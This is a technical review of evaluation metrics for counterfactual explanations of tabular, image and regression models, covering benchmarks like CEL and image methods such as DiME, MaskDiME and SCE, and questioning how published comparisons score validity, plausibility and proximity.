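| Features changed | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | A |
| Log density, relative to A | 0 | +2.25 | B |

The last row depends on the assumption that approved applicants' savings and incomes are independent and normally distributed, with means of 0.40 for savings and 0.70 for income and a standard deviation of 0.10 for each. A's income of 0.50 is unusually low for an approved applicant, so the data are about nine times as dense around B as around A.

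The applicant's circumstances may matter more than any of these measures. If she can't raise her income, only A is useful to her. And if the lender retrains the model and the new version requires a total of 1.05, A and B will both fall short. Savings of 0.60 would protect her against this, but that counterfactual is further away by either distance measure.

### The standard metrics

In the definitions below, *x* is the original input, *x*′ is its counterfactual, *y*′ is the requested output, and *f* is the model.

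- Coverage is the share of inputs for which the method returns any counterfactual.
- Validity is the share of counterfactuals for which *f*(*x*′) = *y*′.
- Proximity is a distance, such as the total absolute change Σ|*x*′ⱼ − *x*ⱼ| or the straight-line distance √Σ(*x*′ⱼ − *x*ⱼ)². Lower is better.
- Sparsity is the share of features for which *x*′ⱼ ≠ *x*ⱼ. Lower is better.
- Plausibility is often log *p*(*x*′ | *y*′), where *p* is an estimate of how dense the data in the requested class are around *x*′. Higher is better.
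- Diversity is the average distance between the counterfactuals in a set.
- Actionability is the share of counterfactuals that respect limits on what a person can change. For example, age can only increase.
- Robustness to retraining is the share of valid counterfactuals for which a retrained model also gives *y*′.

Papers don't always compute validity the same way. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, report a validity of 1.00 for a method called CEM on a small dataset about audited firms, although its coverage of 0.52 means it failed to explain nearly half the cases. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, divide by all the inputs, including those a method fails to explain, which would give CEM a validity of 0.52. Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, in *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual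 Explanations*, generate five counterfactuals for each input and count a success if at least one is valid. If each counterfactual had an independent 50% chance of being valid, validity would be 97%.

Proximity depends on how the evaluator scales the features. Sabu, S and Krishnan (2026), in *PAR*, divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies in the data. If this deviation is 0.10 for savings and 0.20 for income, A's distance is 3 and B's is 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. B is therefore closer under this scaling, although the two tie on total absolute change.

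The sparsity metric is confusing because a low value means that the explanation is sparse, with few changes. Furman and colleagues praise one method for having the "lowest sparsity", but elsewhere in the same paper "higher sparsity" appears to mean fewer changes.

Besides the density estimate, another measure of plausibility is the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how crowded the data are around the counterfactual with how crowded they are around its nearest neighbours. Values near 1 are normal, and much larger values indicate an outlier. A method can guarantee plausibility by returning a real row from the training data, but Yuan and colleagues warn that this can disclose another person's data, such as their income.

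A counterfactual can be plausible without being valid. Sabu and colleagues trained versions of their method that steered counterfactuals toward typical members of the accepted class and away from typical members of the refused class, with no term that rewarded a change in the model's decision. The resulting counterfactuals were valid 87% of the time on the Adult dataset but only 5% of the time on German Credit.

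Yuan and colleagues use "diversity" to describe the alternatives that a method offers to one person, while Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, measure it as the distances between counterfactuals for different people. A method can score well on this second measure while offering each person only one option.

Few comparisons test robustness to retraining. Furman and colleagues mention RobustX, a separate library for it, but leave robustness out of their benchmark. Sabu and colleagues report the average score that a different classifier gives the counterfactuals. An average of 0.7 could mean that all the counterfactuals pass a threshold of 0.5, or that half score 1.0 and half fail with 0.4.

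### From CARLA to CEL

*CARLA* (2021) was among the first benchmarks for counterfactual methods. It is a Python library that combines several datasets, evaluation measures and methods, and researchers still use its code to run older methods. Furman and colleagues object that it does not standardize the whole experimental protocol, including the models, preprocessing and constraints.

Results for the oldest method in common use show why this matters. Wachter's method, published in 2017, looks for the counterfactual that minimises

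ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *y*′) + *C* × distance(*x*, *x*′),

where ℓ is a penalty for missing the requested output and *C* sets the importance of staying close. It uses the model's gradients to move *x*′ step by step. Two studies ran CARLA's version of this method on Adult. Its validity was 0.57 in the study by Zhang, Barr and Paisley and 0.95 in the one by Panagiotou and Ntoutsi. The studies used different classifiers and different selections of features, and either could have caused the gap.

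CEL, which Furman and colleagues published in July 2026, fixes these choices for 14 methods and 18 datasets. The methods fall into three groups:

- Ten local methods produce a separate counterfactual for each input.
- Two global methods, AReS and GLOBE-CE, look for one change that works for everyone with the unwanted prediction.
- Two group-wise methods, GLANCE and T-CREx, look for a change that works for a subgroup.

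For each of the five folds, the protocol has four steps:

1. Train the model on the training rows. For classification, this is a logistic regression or a small neural network.
2. Label the training rows with the model's own predictions, and fit a density estimator to each predicted class.
3. Choose a target class and run each method on the test rows for which the model predicts something else. Datasets with more than two classes are reduced to a pair.
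4. Score the results for validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility.

Because of step 2, a counterfactual is plausible if it resembles inputs that the model assigns to the requested class, whatever their true labels. The density estimator is a masked autoregressive flow, a neural network that learns to transform the data into a simple distribution whose density is known. For tables with both numeric and categorical features, proximity combines the straight-line distance between the numeric features with the number of categorical features that changed, weighted by the number of features of each type.

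#### Local methods

The main comparison of local methods covers seven classification datasets and averages the results over the two models.

| Property | Leading methods | Weaker methods |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | CCHVAE and PPCEF, both consistent | CADEX on mixed data; Artelt, which varied most |
| Proximity | CADEX, then PPCEF and CCHVAE | SACE |
| Sparsity | DiCE, then CEGP and CADEX | |
| Log density | PPCEF and CCHVAE | DiCE and CADEX |
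| Average time | CCHVAE (11.7 seconds) | CEGP (474.4 seconds) |

The methods' designs explain much of this pattern. CADEX makes small changes like those used to fool classifiers, so its counterfactuals stay close to the original but may not resemble real data. CCHVAE searches within a generative model's compressed representation of the data, which keeps its counterfactuals plausible. SACE reuses past cases, and the nearest suitable case may be far from the original. Furman and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every property.

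Averaging over two models can hide a failure on one of them. On a dataset of handwritten digits in the earlier study by Wielopolski and colleagues, CEGP had a validity of 1.00 for logistic regression but only 0.46 for a neural network, an average of 0.73.

#### Global and group-wise methods

Furman and colleagues also ran GLANCE as a global method by giving it a single group. GLANCE and GLOBE-CE had perfect or nearly perfect validity, while AReS did much worse, with a validity of 0.17 on Adult. AReS looks for one fixed change, whereas GLOBE-CE and GLANCE fix only the direction and let the size of the change vary. In the loan example, raising everyone's savings by 0.10 would help an applicant with a total of 0.95 but not one with 0.70. Raising savings by as much as each person needs would help both.

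Among the group-wise methods, GLANCE had higher validity, while T-CREx produced closer and more plausible counterfactuals but rarely succeeded. Furman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. The pattern could also arise because T-CREx succeeds mainly for people near the decision boundary, who need only a small change.

GLANCE matched the validity of local methods, but its counterfactuals fitted the data less well. A change that suits the centre of a group can move members at the edge into regions with little data.

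### Counterfactuals for regression

For regression, CEL's target is the original prediction plus 20% of the target variable's range. Validity is the mean absolute error between this target and the prediction for the counterfactual, so lower values are better.

CEL compares only two methods for regression, Wachter's and CEARM, which searches with Bayesian optimisation. Both had a mean absolute error of about 0.1 on a target scaled from 0 to 1. Wachter's method took 7.4 seconds, compared with 69.5 for CEARM, and its counterfactuals were more plausible. Furman and colleagues call it the clear choice for regression.

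An error of 0.1 is large here, because the requested increase is only 0.2. A method that returned every input unchanged would have an error of 0.2, so the two methods removed only about half of that error. In the Concrete dataset, strengths span about 80 megapascals, so the requested increase is about 16 megapascals and an error of 0.1 would be about 8. Even if Wachter's method is the better of the two, it may not be good enough to use.

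The error also counts overshooting and undershooting equally. If a builder asks for a mix of at least 56 megapascals, predictions of 60 and 52 both have an error of 4, but only the first meets the requirement. An evaluator could also report the share of counterfactuals that reach the target. The fixed increase is also a problem near the top of the range. A mix with a predicted strength of 75 megapascals gets a target of 91, which is stronger than any mix in the dataset, so there may be no realistic counterfactual.

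Two methods are too few to show which approaches suit regression. The main results also cover only three of the five regression datasets, one of them synthetic.

### When a method optimises the density that scores it

PPCEF, one of the two leaders on log density in CEL, adds a penalty to its objective whenever a counterfactual's density falls below a threshold:

max(*δ* − *p*(*x*′ | *y*′), 0).

The threshold *δ* is the median density of the training data. PPCEF estimates *p* with a masked autoregressive flow, and CEL scores every method with the same kind of estimator. Furman and colleagues chose this estimator because of results in the paper that introduced PPCEF, which shares two authors with CEL. If such estimators wrongly assign a high density to some region, PPCEF can move counterfactuals there and still score well.

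Wielopolski and colleagues' results for logistic regression on HELOC show how much the choice of measure can matter. The CBCE method builds counterfactuals from real cases.

| Method | Log density (higher is better) | LOF (near 1 is normal) | Total absolute change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPCEF | 32.42 | 64,700,000 | 0.90 |
| CBCE | 28.01 | 1.10 | 2.84 |
| CEGP | 24.75 | 35,000,000 | 0.26 |
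| Wachter | −15.09 | 265,000,000 | 0.74 |

PPCEF's counterfactuals have the highest density, but their LOF scores mark them as extreme outliers. This doesn't prove that they are implausible, because LOF can become enormous when a dataset contains many identical rows. The data around those rows appear almost infinitely crowded. A third measure, which tests how easily random splits isolate a point from the data, gave PPCEF and CBCE the same score.

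On five of the other six datasets in that study, PPCEF's LOF was between 1.01 and 1.12, so its plausibility doesn't depend only on the density it optimises. The log densities in CEL are good evidence that PPCEF achieves its own objective, but weaker evidence that its counterfactuals are more plausible than those of other methods. The CEL paper concludes that SACE stays closest to the data, although PPCEF and CCHVAE have the highest log densities. A fairer test would use a type of density estimator that none of the methods optimise, fitted to rows not used to train the methods.

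The study of PAR has the same problem in a more direct form. Sabu and colleagues train PAR to maximise the density from a probabilistic circuit, a model built from sums and products of simple distributions, and then use the same circuit to measure how plausible PAR's counterfactuals are.

### When methods work in different feature spaces

PAR divides continuous features into ranges, or bins, and recommends a bin instead of an exact number. Sabu and colleagues compare it with earlier methods that work on the original values. PAR and the earlier methods use separate classifiers and density models, so the study compares counterfactuals for different models.

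The plausibility scores aren't on a common scale either. Sabu and colleagues report the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Suppose a debt figure is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Its density is 0.01, so the score is −ln 0.01 = 4.6. If an evaluator divides the range into four equal bins, each has a probability of 0.25 and the score is −ln 0.25 = 1.4. Binning improves the score by 3.2 even though the applicant and the data are the same, and the effect adds up over several features.

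This could explain part of PAR's lead. The table compares PAR, run without its optional final search, with LiCE, the earlier method with the best plausibility score on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Numeric features | PAR | LiCE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 of 9 | 11.76 | 12.85 | 1.09 |
| German Credit | 7 of 20 | 18.18 | 29.54 | 11.36 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 of 10 | 16.96 | 27.41 | 10.45 |

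The lead is small on the dataset with the fewest numeric features, as we would expect if much of the lead came from the bins. We can't tell from three datasets whether it did, because they also differ in many other ways.

Bins affect the other metrics too. A rise in income from 2,100 to 2,150 counts as a change in the original features, but not in the binned ones if both values fall in the same bin. Validity depends on the decision threshold as well as the classifier. On Give Me Some Credit, Sabu and colleagues set PAR's threshold at 0.06 because its classifier gives nearly everyone a low score. One reduced version of PAR had an average score of 0.15, yet 96% of its counterfactuals counted as valid. The full method's average score was much higher, so its validity depends less on the low threshold.

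Actionability seems to be calculated with a different denominator for PAR than for the earlier methods. For the earlier methods, it never exceeds validity on any dataset, which suggests that only valid counterfactuals could count as actionable. But PAR's actionability is 100% even where its validity is 85.7%. The running times also come from separate reports, so PAR's large advantage in speed may partly reflect different computers.

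An evaluator could avoid most of these problems by converting each recommended bin to a typical value, such as its median, and scoring every method with the same classifier and density model. CEL's software can convert processed features back to the original ones. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi also use one classifier for all methods and compute every metric on the original features.

### When averages leave out the failures

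Averaging distance only over valid counterfactuals can favor a method that fails on harder cases. Suppose the nearest valid counterfactual is at a distance of 0.10 for ten applicants and 0.50 for ten others. A method that finds it only for the first ten has an average distance of 0.10, while a method that finds it for all twenty averages 0.30. The second method scores three times worse on proximity, although it does at least as well for every applicant.

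Including the invalid counterfactuals in the average doesn't solve the problem, because an attempt that stops before changing the prediction has moved only a short distance from the original input. A method that returned the applicant unchanged would have a distance of zero. Zhang, Barr and Paisley average over all counterfactuals, and in their results for the Adult dataset, Wachter's method has by far the lowest distance (0.27) and also the lowest validity (0.57).

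Panagiotou and Ntoutsi compute every metric except validity over valid counterfactuals only. Their method, FlowCF, learns how to move inputs from one class to the other, then learns which of the changes it can drop. They tested it on 1,000 inputs from each of six datasets and compared it with six earlier methods. On average, it changed 29% of the numeric features, while each of the others changed at least 89%. Its average validity was 0.94, compared with 1.00 for DiCE and for DiCoFlex, another generative method.

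Such averages can be misleading. In their results for the Credit Default dataset, a method called REVISE ranks third of seven on proximity, although it found valid counterfactuals for only 22% of the inputs.

The table uses the published figures to compare FlowCF with the closest method that succeeded for every input. Distances are the average change per numeric feature, in standard deviations. The last column gives the average change that FlowCF's failed cases would have needed for its lead to disappear.

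| Dataset | FlowCF validity | FlowCF distance | Closest fully valid method | Change needed in failed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.986 | 0.048 | DiCoFlex, 1.019 | 69 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.888 | 0.052 | DiCoFlex, 1.081 | 9.2 |
| Credit Default | 0.841 | 0.050 | DiCE, 0.111 | 0.43 |
| Lending Club | 0.970 | 0.268 | DiCE, 0.558 | 9.9 |
| MAGIC | 0.950 | 0.358 | DiCE, 0.363 | 0.46 |
| HTRU2 | 0.997 | 0.580 | DiCE, 0.716 | 46 |

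To erase FlowCF's lead on four of the datasets, its failed cases would need an average change of more than nine standard deviations in every numeric feature. That is hardly credible, so leaving out the failed cases does not explain the lead there. On MAGIC, a change of 0.46 would be enough to erase the lead, only a little more than the 0.358 that FlowCF needed for the cases it solved. On Credit Default, the change required is 0.43, which is far above FlowCF's own average, but three of the other methods averaged between 0.5 and 0.7. FlowCF's lead on these two datasets could therefore come from leaving out the difficult cases.

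FlowCF would keep its lead on numeric sparsity on all six datasets even if every failed case had required changes to all the numeric features. On Credit Default, it would have changed 34% of numeric features, compared with DiCE's 90%.

But the comparison of numeric sparsity counts every change to a number, however small. Several of the other methods rebuild the whole row with a generative model, which can alter a number slightly without any practical effect. Ignoring changes too small to matter would make the comparison fairer to these methods.

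FlowCF also changes more categories than some of the other methods. On the Adult dataset, it changes 25% of the four numeric features and 49% of the eight categorical ones, or about 4.9 features in total. DiCE changes 77% of the numeric features and 1% of the categorical ones, or about 3.2 in total. DiCE's explanations are therefore shorter on this dataset, although its numeric changes are much larger. The study reports no measure of plausibility, which several of the other methods were designed to improve.

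Evaluators can compare two methods more fairly by using only the inputs for which both succeeded and reporting how many inputs this leaves. Doing this for all seven methods at once would work badly. On Credit Default, for example, the comparison would be limited to the 22% of inputs for which REVISE succeeded, which are probably the easiest ones.

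## Counterfactual images and how they are scored

Distance from the original input is a reasonable way to choose between counterfactuals for a table with a dozen features. It works badly for photographs, because a method can flip the prediction by changing tens of thousands of pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

Suppose a linear classifier takes 50,000 pixels as input, each between 0 and 1, with weights of +0.01 or −0.01. It gives one photograph a logit of 1 for "smiling", which is a probability of 0.73. Shifting every pixel by 0.004, about one of 255 brightness steps, in the direction that lowers the logit reduces it by 50,000 × 0.01 × 0.004 = 2, and the probability falls to 0.27. The straight-line distance between the two images is 0.004 × √50,000 = 0.9. Repainting a mouth of 500 pixels by 0.5 each gives a distance of 11.2. The first change is valid and has a much smaller distance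 than the second, but it is invisible. It describes the model's behaviour correctly, but a person comparing the two photographs would learn nothing from it. Researchers call such a change an adversarial example.

*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) compares two ways of searching for counterfactual images, using a network that distinguishes handwritten fours from nines. Searching directly over the pixels changed 96.9% of them, mostly by small amounts. Searching within the compressed representation of an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, changed 29.7%, mainly around the digit.

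Most recent methods use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. They add some noise to a photograph and remove it step by step, while the classifier's gradients steer the result towards the requested class. Because the diffusion model has learned what photographs look like, the gradients tend to produce a visible change such as a smile. DiME uses the gradients to steer the denoising, whereas ACE searches for an adversarial change and passes the image through the diffusion model to filter out patterns that resemble noise.

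### The usual measures

| Measure | What it computes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Another name for validity | Invisible noise can reach 100% |
| FID (lower is better) | Distance between two sets of images in the features of an image network | Unchanged pixels improve it |
| LPIPS and other feature distances | Difference between an image and its counterfactual in a network's activations | Large changes count against a method even if the model requires them |
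| Attributes changed (lower) | Average number of listed attributes, such as glasses, that differ | Changes outside the list don't count |
| Diversity (higher) | Average difference between several counterfactuals for one image | Irrelevant changes to the background improve it |

A counterfactual method can flip every prediction and still produce poor images. In *MaskDiME*, Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of their method with strong steering and no limit on where the image could change. Every counterfactual on CelebA flipped the prediction, but the images had visible artefacts and an FID of 15.94. Restricting the changes to regions with large classifier gradients kept the flip rate at 100% and lowered the FID to 0.71. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) also reports that rival methods with slightly higher success rates often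 badly degraded the image.

To compute FID, the evaluator fits a normal distribution to the network features of each set of images. With means *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, the formula is

FID = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A method that returned every photograph unchanged would get a perfect FID of 0 against the originals. A variant called sFID reduces this problem by comparing counterfactuals made from one half of the photographs with the other half. For MaskDiME on CelebA smiles, sFID is 3.29.

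Neither version checks whether a counterfactual resembles the class it is supposed to belong to. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from heartbeat recordings, using a different distance between distributions. An earlier method produced counterfactuals that were closer than those from the paper's method to the originals (0.45 against 0.57) and to the data as a whole (0.027 against 0.035), but they still looked like heartbeats of the original class. The paper's method had smaller distances when each class was compared separately (0.096 and 0.15 against 0.22 and 0.21).

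For faces, evaluators often use a face-recognition network to measure how close a counterfactual is to the original image. This works better for counterfactuals that change a smile than for those that change age, because changing age alters the features the network uses to recognise people. Evaluators also count how many attributes changed, using a separate classifier for CelebA's 40 labels. If the model under study uses glasses to judge age, a counterfactual that correctly adds glasses scores worse because the glasses count as an extra change.

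Diversity scores have a similar problem. Over five runs per image, the average LPIPS distance was 0.214 for DiME, 0.040 for MaskDiME and 0.017 for ACE. Guo and colleagues attribute much of DiME's higher score to changes in the background.

The stopping rule also affects the scores. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stops searching once the requested class reaches a probability of 0.85. On photographs from CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution version of CelebA, stopping early lowered the FID from 3.47 to 1.98 and the number of changed attributes from 1.42 to 1.22. It also lowered COUT, a measure of how strongly the model's output shifts, from 0.66 to 0.62. Two methods with different stopping rules may therefore score differently even if they search equally well.

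### Whether the change flips another classifier

An adversarial change usually exploits details of one network's weights, so evaluators can check for one by testing a counterfactual on other classifiers. The result depends on how they trained those classifiers. Suppose that training photographs of smiling people tend to have a copyright tag in the corner, and that the model has learned to use both. The table shows which changes we would expect to flip the predictions of three other networks. A distilled copy is a new network trained to reproduce the model's outputs.

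| Change that flips the model | Distilled copy | New classifier, same data | New classifier, data in which tags and smiles are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise fitted to the model's weights | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Tag removed | Probably | Probably | No |
| Smile removed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Removing the tag fails on the last classifier, even though it reveals what a developer needs to know about the model. Choosing explanation methods by how often their counterfactuals flip independent classifiers would favour methods that show features most classifiers learn over methods that expose a fault in one classifier.

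Passing the test is also ambiguous, because a counterfactual usually contains several changes. If a generator removes the smile and slightly darkens the background, the second classifier may respond to the smile while the model under study responds to the background. The counterfactual would then pass by changing a real feature of the data that had little effect on the model's decision. An evaluator can separate the effects by making each change alone and rerunning the model.

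Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, take counterfactuals that would fail an ordinary transfer test and use them to help remove the model's shortcut. Their "oracle" is a classifier trained on data without the misleading correlation. If a counterfactual changes the model's prediction but not the oracle's, they add the image to the training data with its original label and retrain the model.

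### Planted shortcuts and three criteria

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that the field has concentrated too much on image quality and small changes. A crude image that reveals the model's shortcut is more useful, in their view, than a beautiful one that doesn't. They propose three criteria and measure them only on counterfactuals that flip the model:

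- Fidelity has two measures. The non-adversarial rate is the share that also flip a distilled copy. The dominant rate compares how often the counterfactuals change the model's main feature with how often that feature really dominates.
- Understandability is the sparsity of the changes in a set of meaningful attributes, 1 − (average of the other changes)/(largest change). Changes of 4, 1 and 1 give 0.75.
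- Sufficiency is the diversity of two counterfactuals for the same image, computed as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their attribute changes.

The dominant rate can exceed 100% because it is not a percentage of cases. SCE, the method that the paper introduces, gets 103.9% on one dataset. Values above 100% mean that a method changes the main feature too often, so a higher rate is not always better.

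SCE first distils the model into a smoother copy and uses the copy's gradients to search for counterfactuals. It also resets unimportant regions to the original pixels and prevents each new counterfactual from repeating an earlier change.

Three of their datasets contain a planted shortcut. In one version of CelebA, a copyright tag in the bottom right corner tends to appear with smiles. In Square, an artificial dataset, the label depends on the brightness of a small square, which is correlated with the brightness of the background. In a subset of Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, all the malignant samples come from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

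The published non-adversarial rates cover only the images for which a method flipped the model's prediction. ACE scores 100% on Square, but it flipped the prediction for only 3.4% of the images. Multiplying the non-adversarial rate by the published flip rate gives the share of all images for which a method flipped the predictions of both the model and the distilled copy.

| Task and network | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
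|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA smile, ResNet-18 | 97% | 91% | 78% | 75% |
| CelebA blond hair, ResNet-18 | 41% | 59% | 39% | 89% |
| CelebA smile with tag, ResNet-18 | 19% | 11% | 9% | 94% |
| CelebA smile with tag, vision transformer | 32% | 14% | 8% | 42% |
| Square, ResNet-18 | 3% | 9% | 9% | 96% |
| Camelyon17, ResNet-18 | 16% | 41% | 47% | 53% |

SCE ranks last on ordinary smiles, the most common test in the field, and first on every other test. Part of its lead may come from how the tests are set up, because SCE searches on one distilled copy of the model and the evaluator checks the result on another, while the other methods search only on the original model.

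Bender and colleagues also measure gain. They retrain the model with the help of the counterfactuals and an oracle, then measure what share of its errors disappears on test data without the shortcut. This measure doesn't use the distilled copy. An increase in accuracy from 60% to 80% would be a gain of 50%. For the ResNet-18 trained on tagged photographs, the gain was 69.6% with SCE, 37.8% with ACE, 8.3% with FastDiME and 3.0% with DiME. On Camelyon17, SCE's lead over FastDiME was smaller, 22.0% against 16.3%.

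These gains are good evidence that SCE's images help to repair a model, but weaker evidence that a person would recognise the shortcut in them, because the oracle can respond to changes that people overlook. In examples from Square, though, SCE visibly changed the background, while the other methods' images were hard to distinguish from the originals. SCE's images also serve as extra training data, which could improve the model for reasons unrelated to explanation.

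The smoothing seems to matter most. Without it, SCE's flip rate on Square fell from 100% to 2%. Removing the mechanism for diversity lowered the diversity score from 95.5 to 7.4 but lowered the gain only from 93.4% to 89.9%. However, Square has a single planted shortcut, and a second explanation would be more useful for a model with several shortcuts.

### Image regressors

*Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) replaces the target class with a target value, as CEL does for tables. For a network that estimates age from a photograph, the target age is 80 for faces labelled young and 10 for faces labelled old. The search minimises the squared difference between the prediction and the target, and stops when the absolute difference is at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that scale covers 100 years, the tolerance is five years.

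AC-RE and Diff-AE-RE are adapted from existing methods. AC-RE is a version of ACE that works on pixels. Diff-AE-RE changes the compressed code of a diffusion autoencoder, which stores high-level features such as face shape separately from fine detail.

To measure success, they trained a second regressor and averaged the absolute difference between the two regressors' predictions for the counterfactuals. This "Oracle MAE" was 0.260 for AC-RE and 0.184 for Diff-AE-RE, where lower is better. Even the lower figure would mean a disagreement of about 18 years. Oracle MAE also doesn't measure whether a counterfactual reached its target, so a method that returned every photograph unchanged would probably score well. Evaluators therefore need to report the remaining distance from the target too. Like any transfer test, Oracle MAE also penalises a counterfactual that correctly shows a peculiarity of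 the first regressor.

Ha and Bender could measure the result directly on artificial images of a red square, where the task is to predict how red the square is. AC-RE missed the requested colour by 0.130 on average and Diff-AE-RE by 0.167. AC-RE also altered the background less (0.012 against 0.032).

The AC-RE paper's comparison with methods for classifiers is unreliable. It tests AC-RE on CelebA-HQ, but its figures for the earlier methods match those that Guo and colleagues list for the lower-resolution CelebA. AC-RE changed 2.68 attributes on average, which looks better than the 3.20 given for one version of ACE, but the figure for that version on CelebA-HQ is 1.53.

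The most convincing result is about glasses, which Diff-AE-RE often added to raise the regressor's predicted age for a young face. Older people may wear glasses more often in the generator's training photographs, which could have explained the addition. Ha and Bender therefore used a separate image editor to put glasses on several people, and the predicted age rose by seven years on average. They did not repaint the same area without glasses, which would have shown how much of the rise came from the editing. Diff-AE-RE also added an earring to one face when the target age rose from 20 to 40, but the earring was not tested with a separate editor, so it could have come from the generator alone.

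### Diffusion methods compared in 2026

*CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) includes one of the most recent comparisons. The table combines its results with those for FiRe, which CLEAR leaves out. The tasks are to add or remove a smile in CelebA-HQ images and to turn a sorrel horse into a zebra, or the reverse, in ImageNet images. RCSB changes only a region that it selects with Integrated Gradients.

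| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: attributes changed | Smile: flip rate | Horse and zebra: FID | Horse and zebra: flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 2.63 | 97.0% | 222.9 | 0.0% |
| ACE (ℓ₁ version) | 3.21 | 1.56 | 95.0% | 84.5 | 47.0% |
| RCSB | 3.04 | 1.22 | 98.9% | 8.0 | 94.7% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 1.41 | 99.4% | 32.5 | 99.7% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 1.22 | 99.9% | not tested | not tested |
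| CLEAR | 2.18 | 1.30 | 99.6% | 24.3 | 99.9% |

The newer methods score almost the same on the smile task, and the published tables give no uncertainty intervals. ImageNet is harder, and DiME fails completely on it. RCSB has by far the lowest FID there, although it flips slightly fewer images than MaskDiME and CLEAR.

None of these figures measures whether the visible change is what altered the prediction. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the field generally lacks correct answers to compare with. They also took many of the older methods' results from earlier papers instead of rerunning the methods.

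### What a generator can't show

A counterfactual can only contain changes its generator can make. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the autoencoder rarely altered the black pixels near the border. If a classifier had relied on a mark in the corner, the search for counterfactuals would probably have missed it.

Generators also make unrequested changes. Diff-AE-RE lost the fine noise in the images of squares and sometimes moved the square slightly. Methods that work on a compressed image, such as CLEAR, have to decompress it afterwards, which alters regions that should stay the same. CLEAR corrects this by copying back the original pixels outside an editable region. Without this step, the mean squared error outside that region was 0.011.

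CLEAR selects the editable region with GradCAM. For smiles, it keeps the highest-ranked 5% of pixels and discards all but the largest connected area. The region can move during the search, but the final image can't show changes to both the mouth and a tag in the corner. Zeng and colleagues note that the error outside the region is zero by construction, so it doesn't show that they chose the right region.

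Another approach is to train a generator for the particular classifier, as StylEx does, according to *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025). With any generator, an evaluator can run the image through it without steering and check how much the classifier's score changes. Ha and Bender similarly display changes relative to the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, so that reconstruction errors don't look like part of the explanation.

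## Samples that a model prefers and how they are checked

A counterfactual search starts from one input and changes it, but some questions about a model aren't about a particular input, such as which images it labels "goldfish" in general, or for which applicants two credit models disagree. To answer these questions, an algorithm can generate a collection of inputs meant to show the behaviour in question, called preferred samples. A collection can pass one of three checks and fail the others. Evaluators can check whether the model shows the behaviour on these inputs, whether the algorithm sampled them in the right proportions, and whether conclusions based on them hold for real data.

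### From a question to a distribution

Kıral and colleagues turn each guidance function *G*, which is low where the model shows the behaviour, into a probability distribution over inputs, called a Gibbs distribution:

*p*(*x*) ∝ exp(−*G*(*x*)/*τ*).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the distribution concentrates on inputs with low values of *G*. Lowering *G* by 1 makes an input 2.7 times as probable when *τ* = 1 and about 22,000 times as probable when *τ* = 0.1. Earlier researchers had derived a similar function from a classifier's logits, but they used it mainly to imitate the training data.

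To find inputs for which the model *f*(*x*) = 2*x* outputs 4, we can use the guidance function *G* = ½(2*x* − 4)² = 2(*x* − 2)². The Gibbs distribution is then normal with mean 2 and variance *τ*/4, so the outputs centre on 4.

If the user also wants inputs near 0 and adds 2*x*² to *G*, the sum equals 4(*x* − 1)² + 4. The mean then moves to 1, where the model's output is 2. With *τ* = 0.1, the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.22, so the requested output of 4 is almost nine standard deviations away. Even a sampler that draws from this distribution perfectly would almost never produce it.

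A high temperature can cause a similar failure. Suppose *G* is 0 for the 1% of inputs that show the behaviour and 1 for all others. Even with perfect sampling, only 2.7% of samples show the behaviour when *τ* = 1, because the other inputs are so numerous, compared with 99.6% when *τ* = 0.1.

The table gives *G* for four kinds of question. *y*′ is the requested output, *g* is a second model, and ℓ is a penalty for missing a label, usually the negative log of that label's probability. *H* is the entropy of the class probabilities, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The averages are over versions *f*θ of the model with slightly different parameters.

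| Samples | *G* for classification | *G* for regression |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-label: the model gives the output *y*′ | ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*′) | ½(*f*(*x*) − *y*′)² |
| Prediction-risky: the model is undecided | (*f*(*x*) − *α*)² for two classes with cut-off *α*; −*H*(*f*(*x*)) for more | (*f*(*x*) − *α*)², if someone acts on a threshold *α* |
| Parameter-sensitive: small parameter changes alter the output | Average of ℓ(*f*θ(*x*), 1 − *f*(*x*)) | Average of exp(−(*f*θ(*x*) − *f*(*x*))²/*σ*²) |
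| Model-contrasting: two models disagree | ℓ(*f*(*x*), 1 − *g*(*x*)) | exp(−(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²/*σ*²) |

The regression entry for undecided predictions extends the paper's formula, because a regressor has no decision boundary of its own. The classification formulas with "1 −" are for two classes. In the regression formulas with *σ*, *G* is 1 when the outputs agree and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The user sets what counts as a large difference by choosing *σ*.

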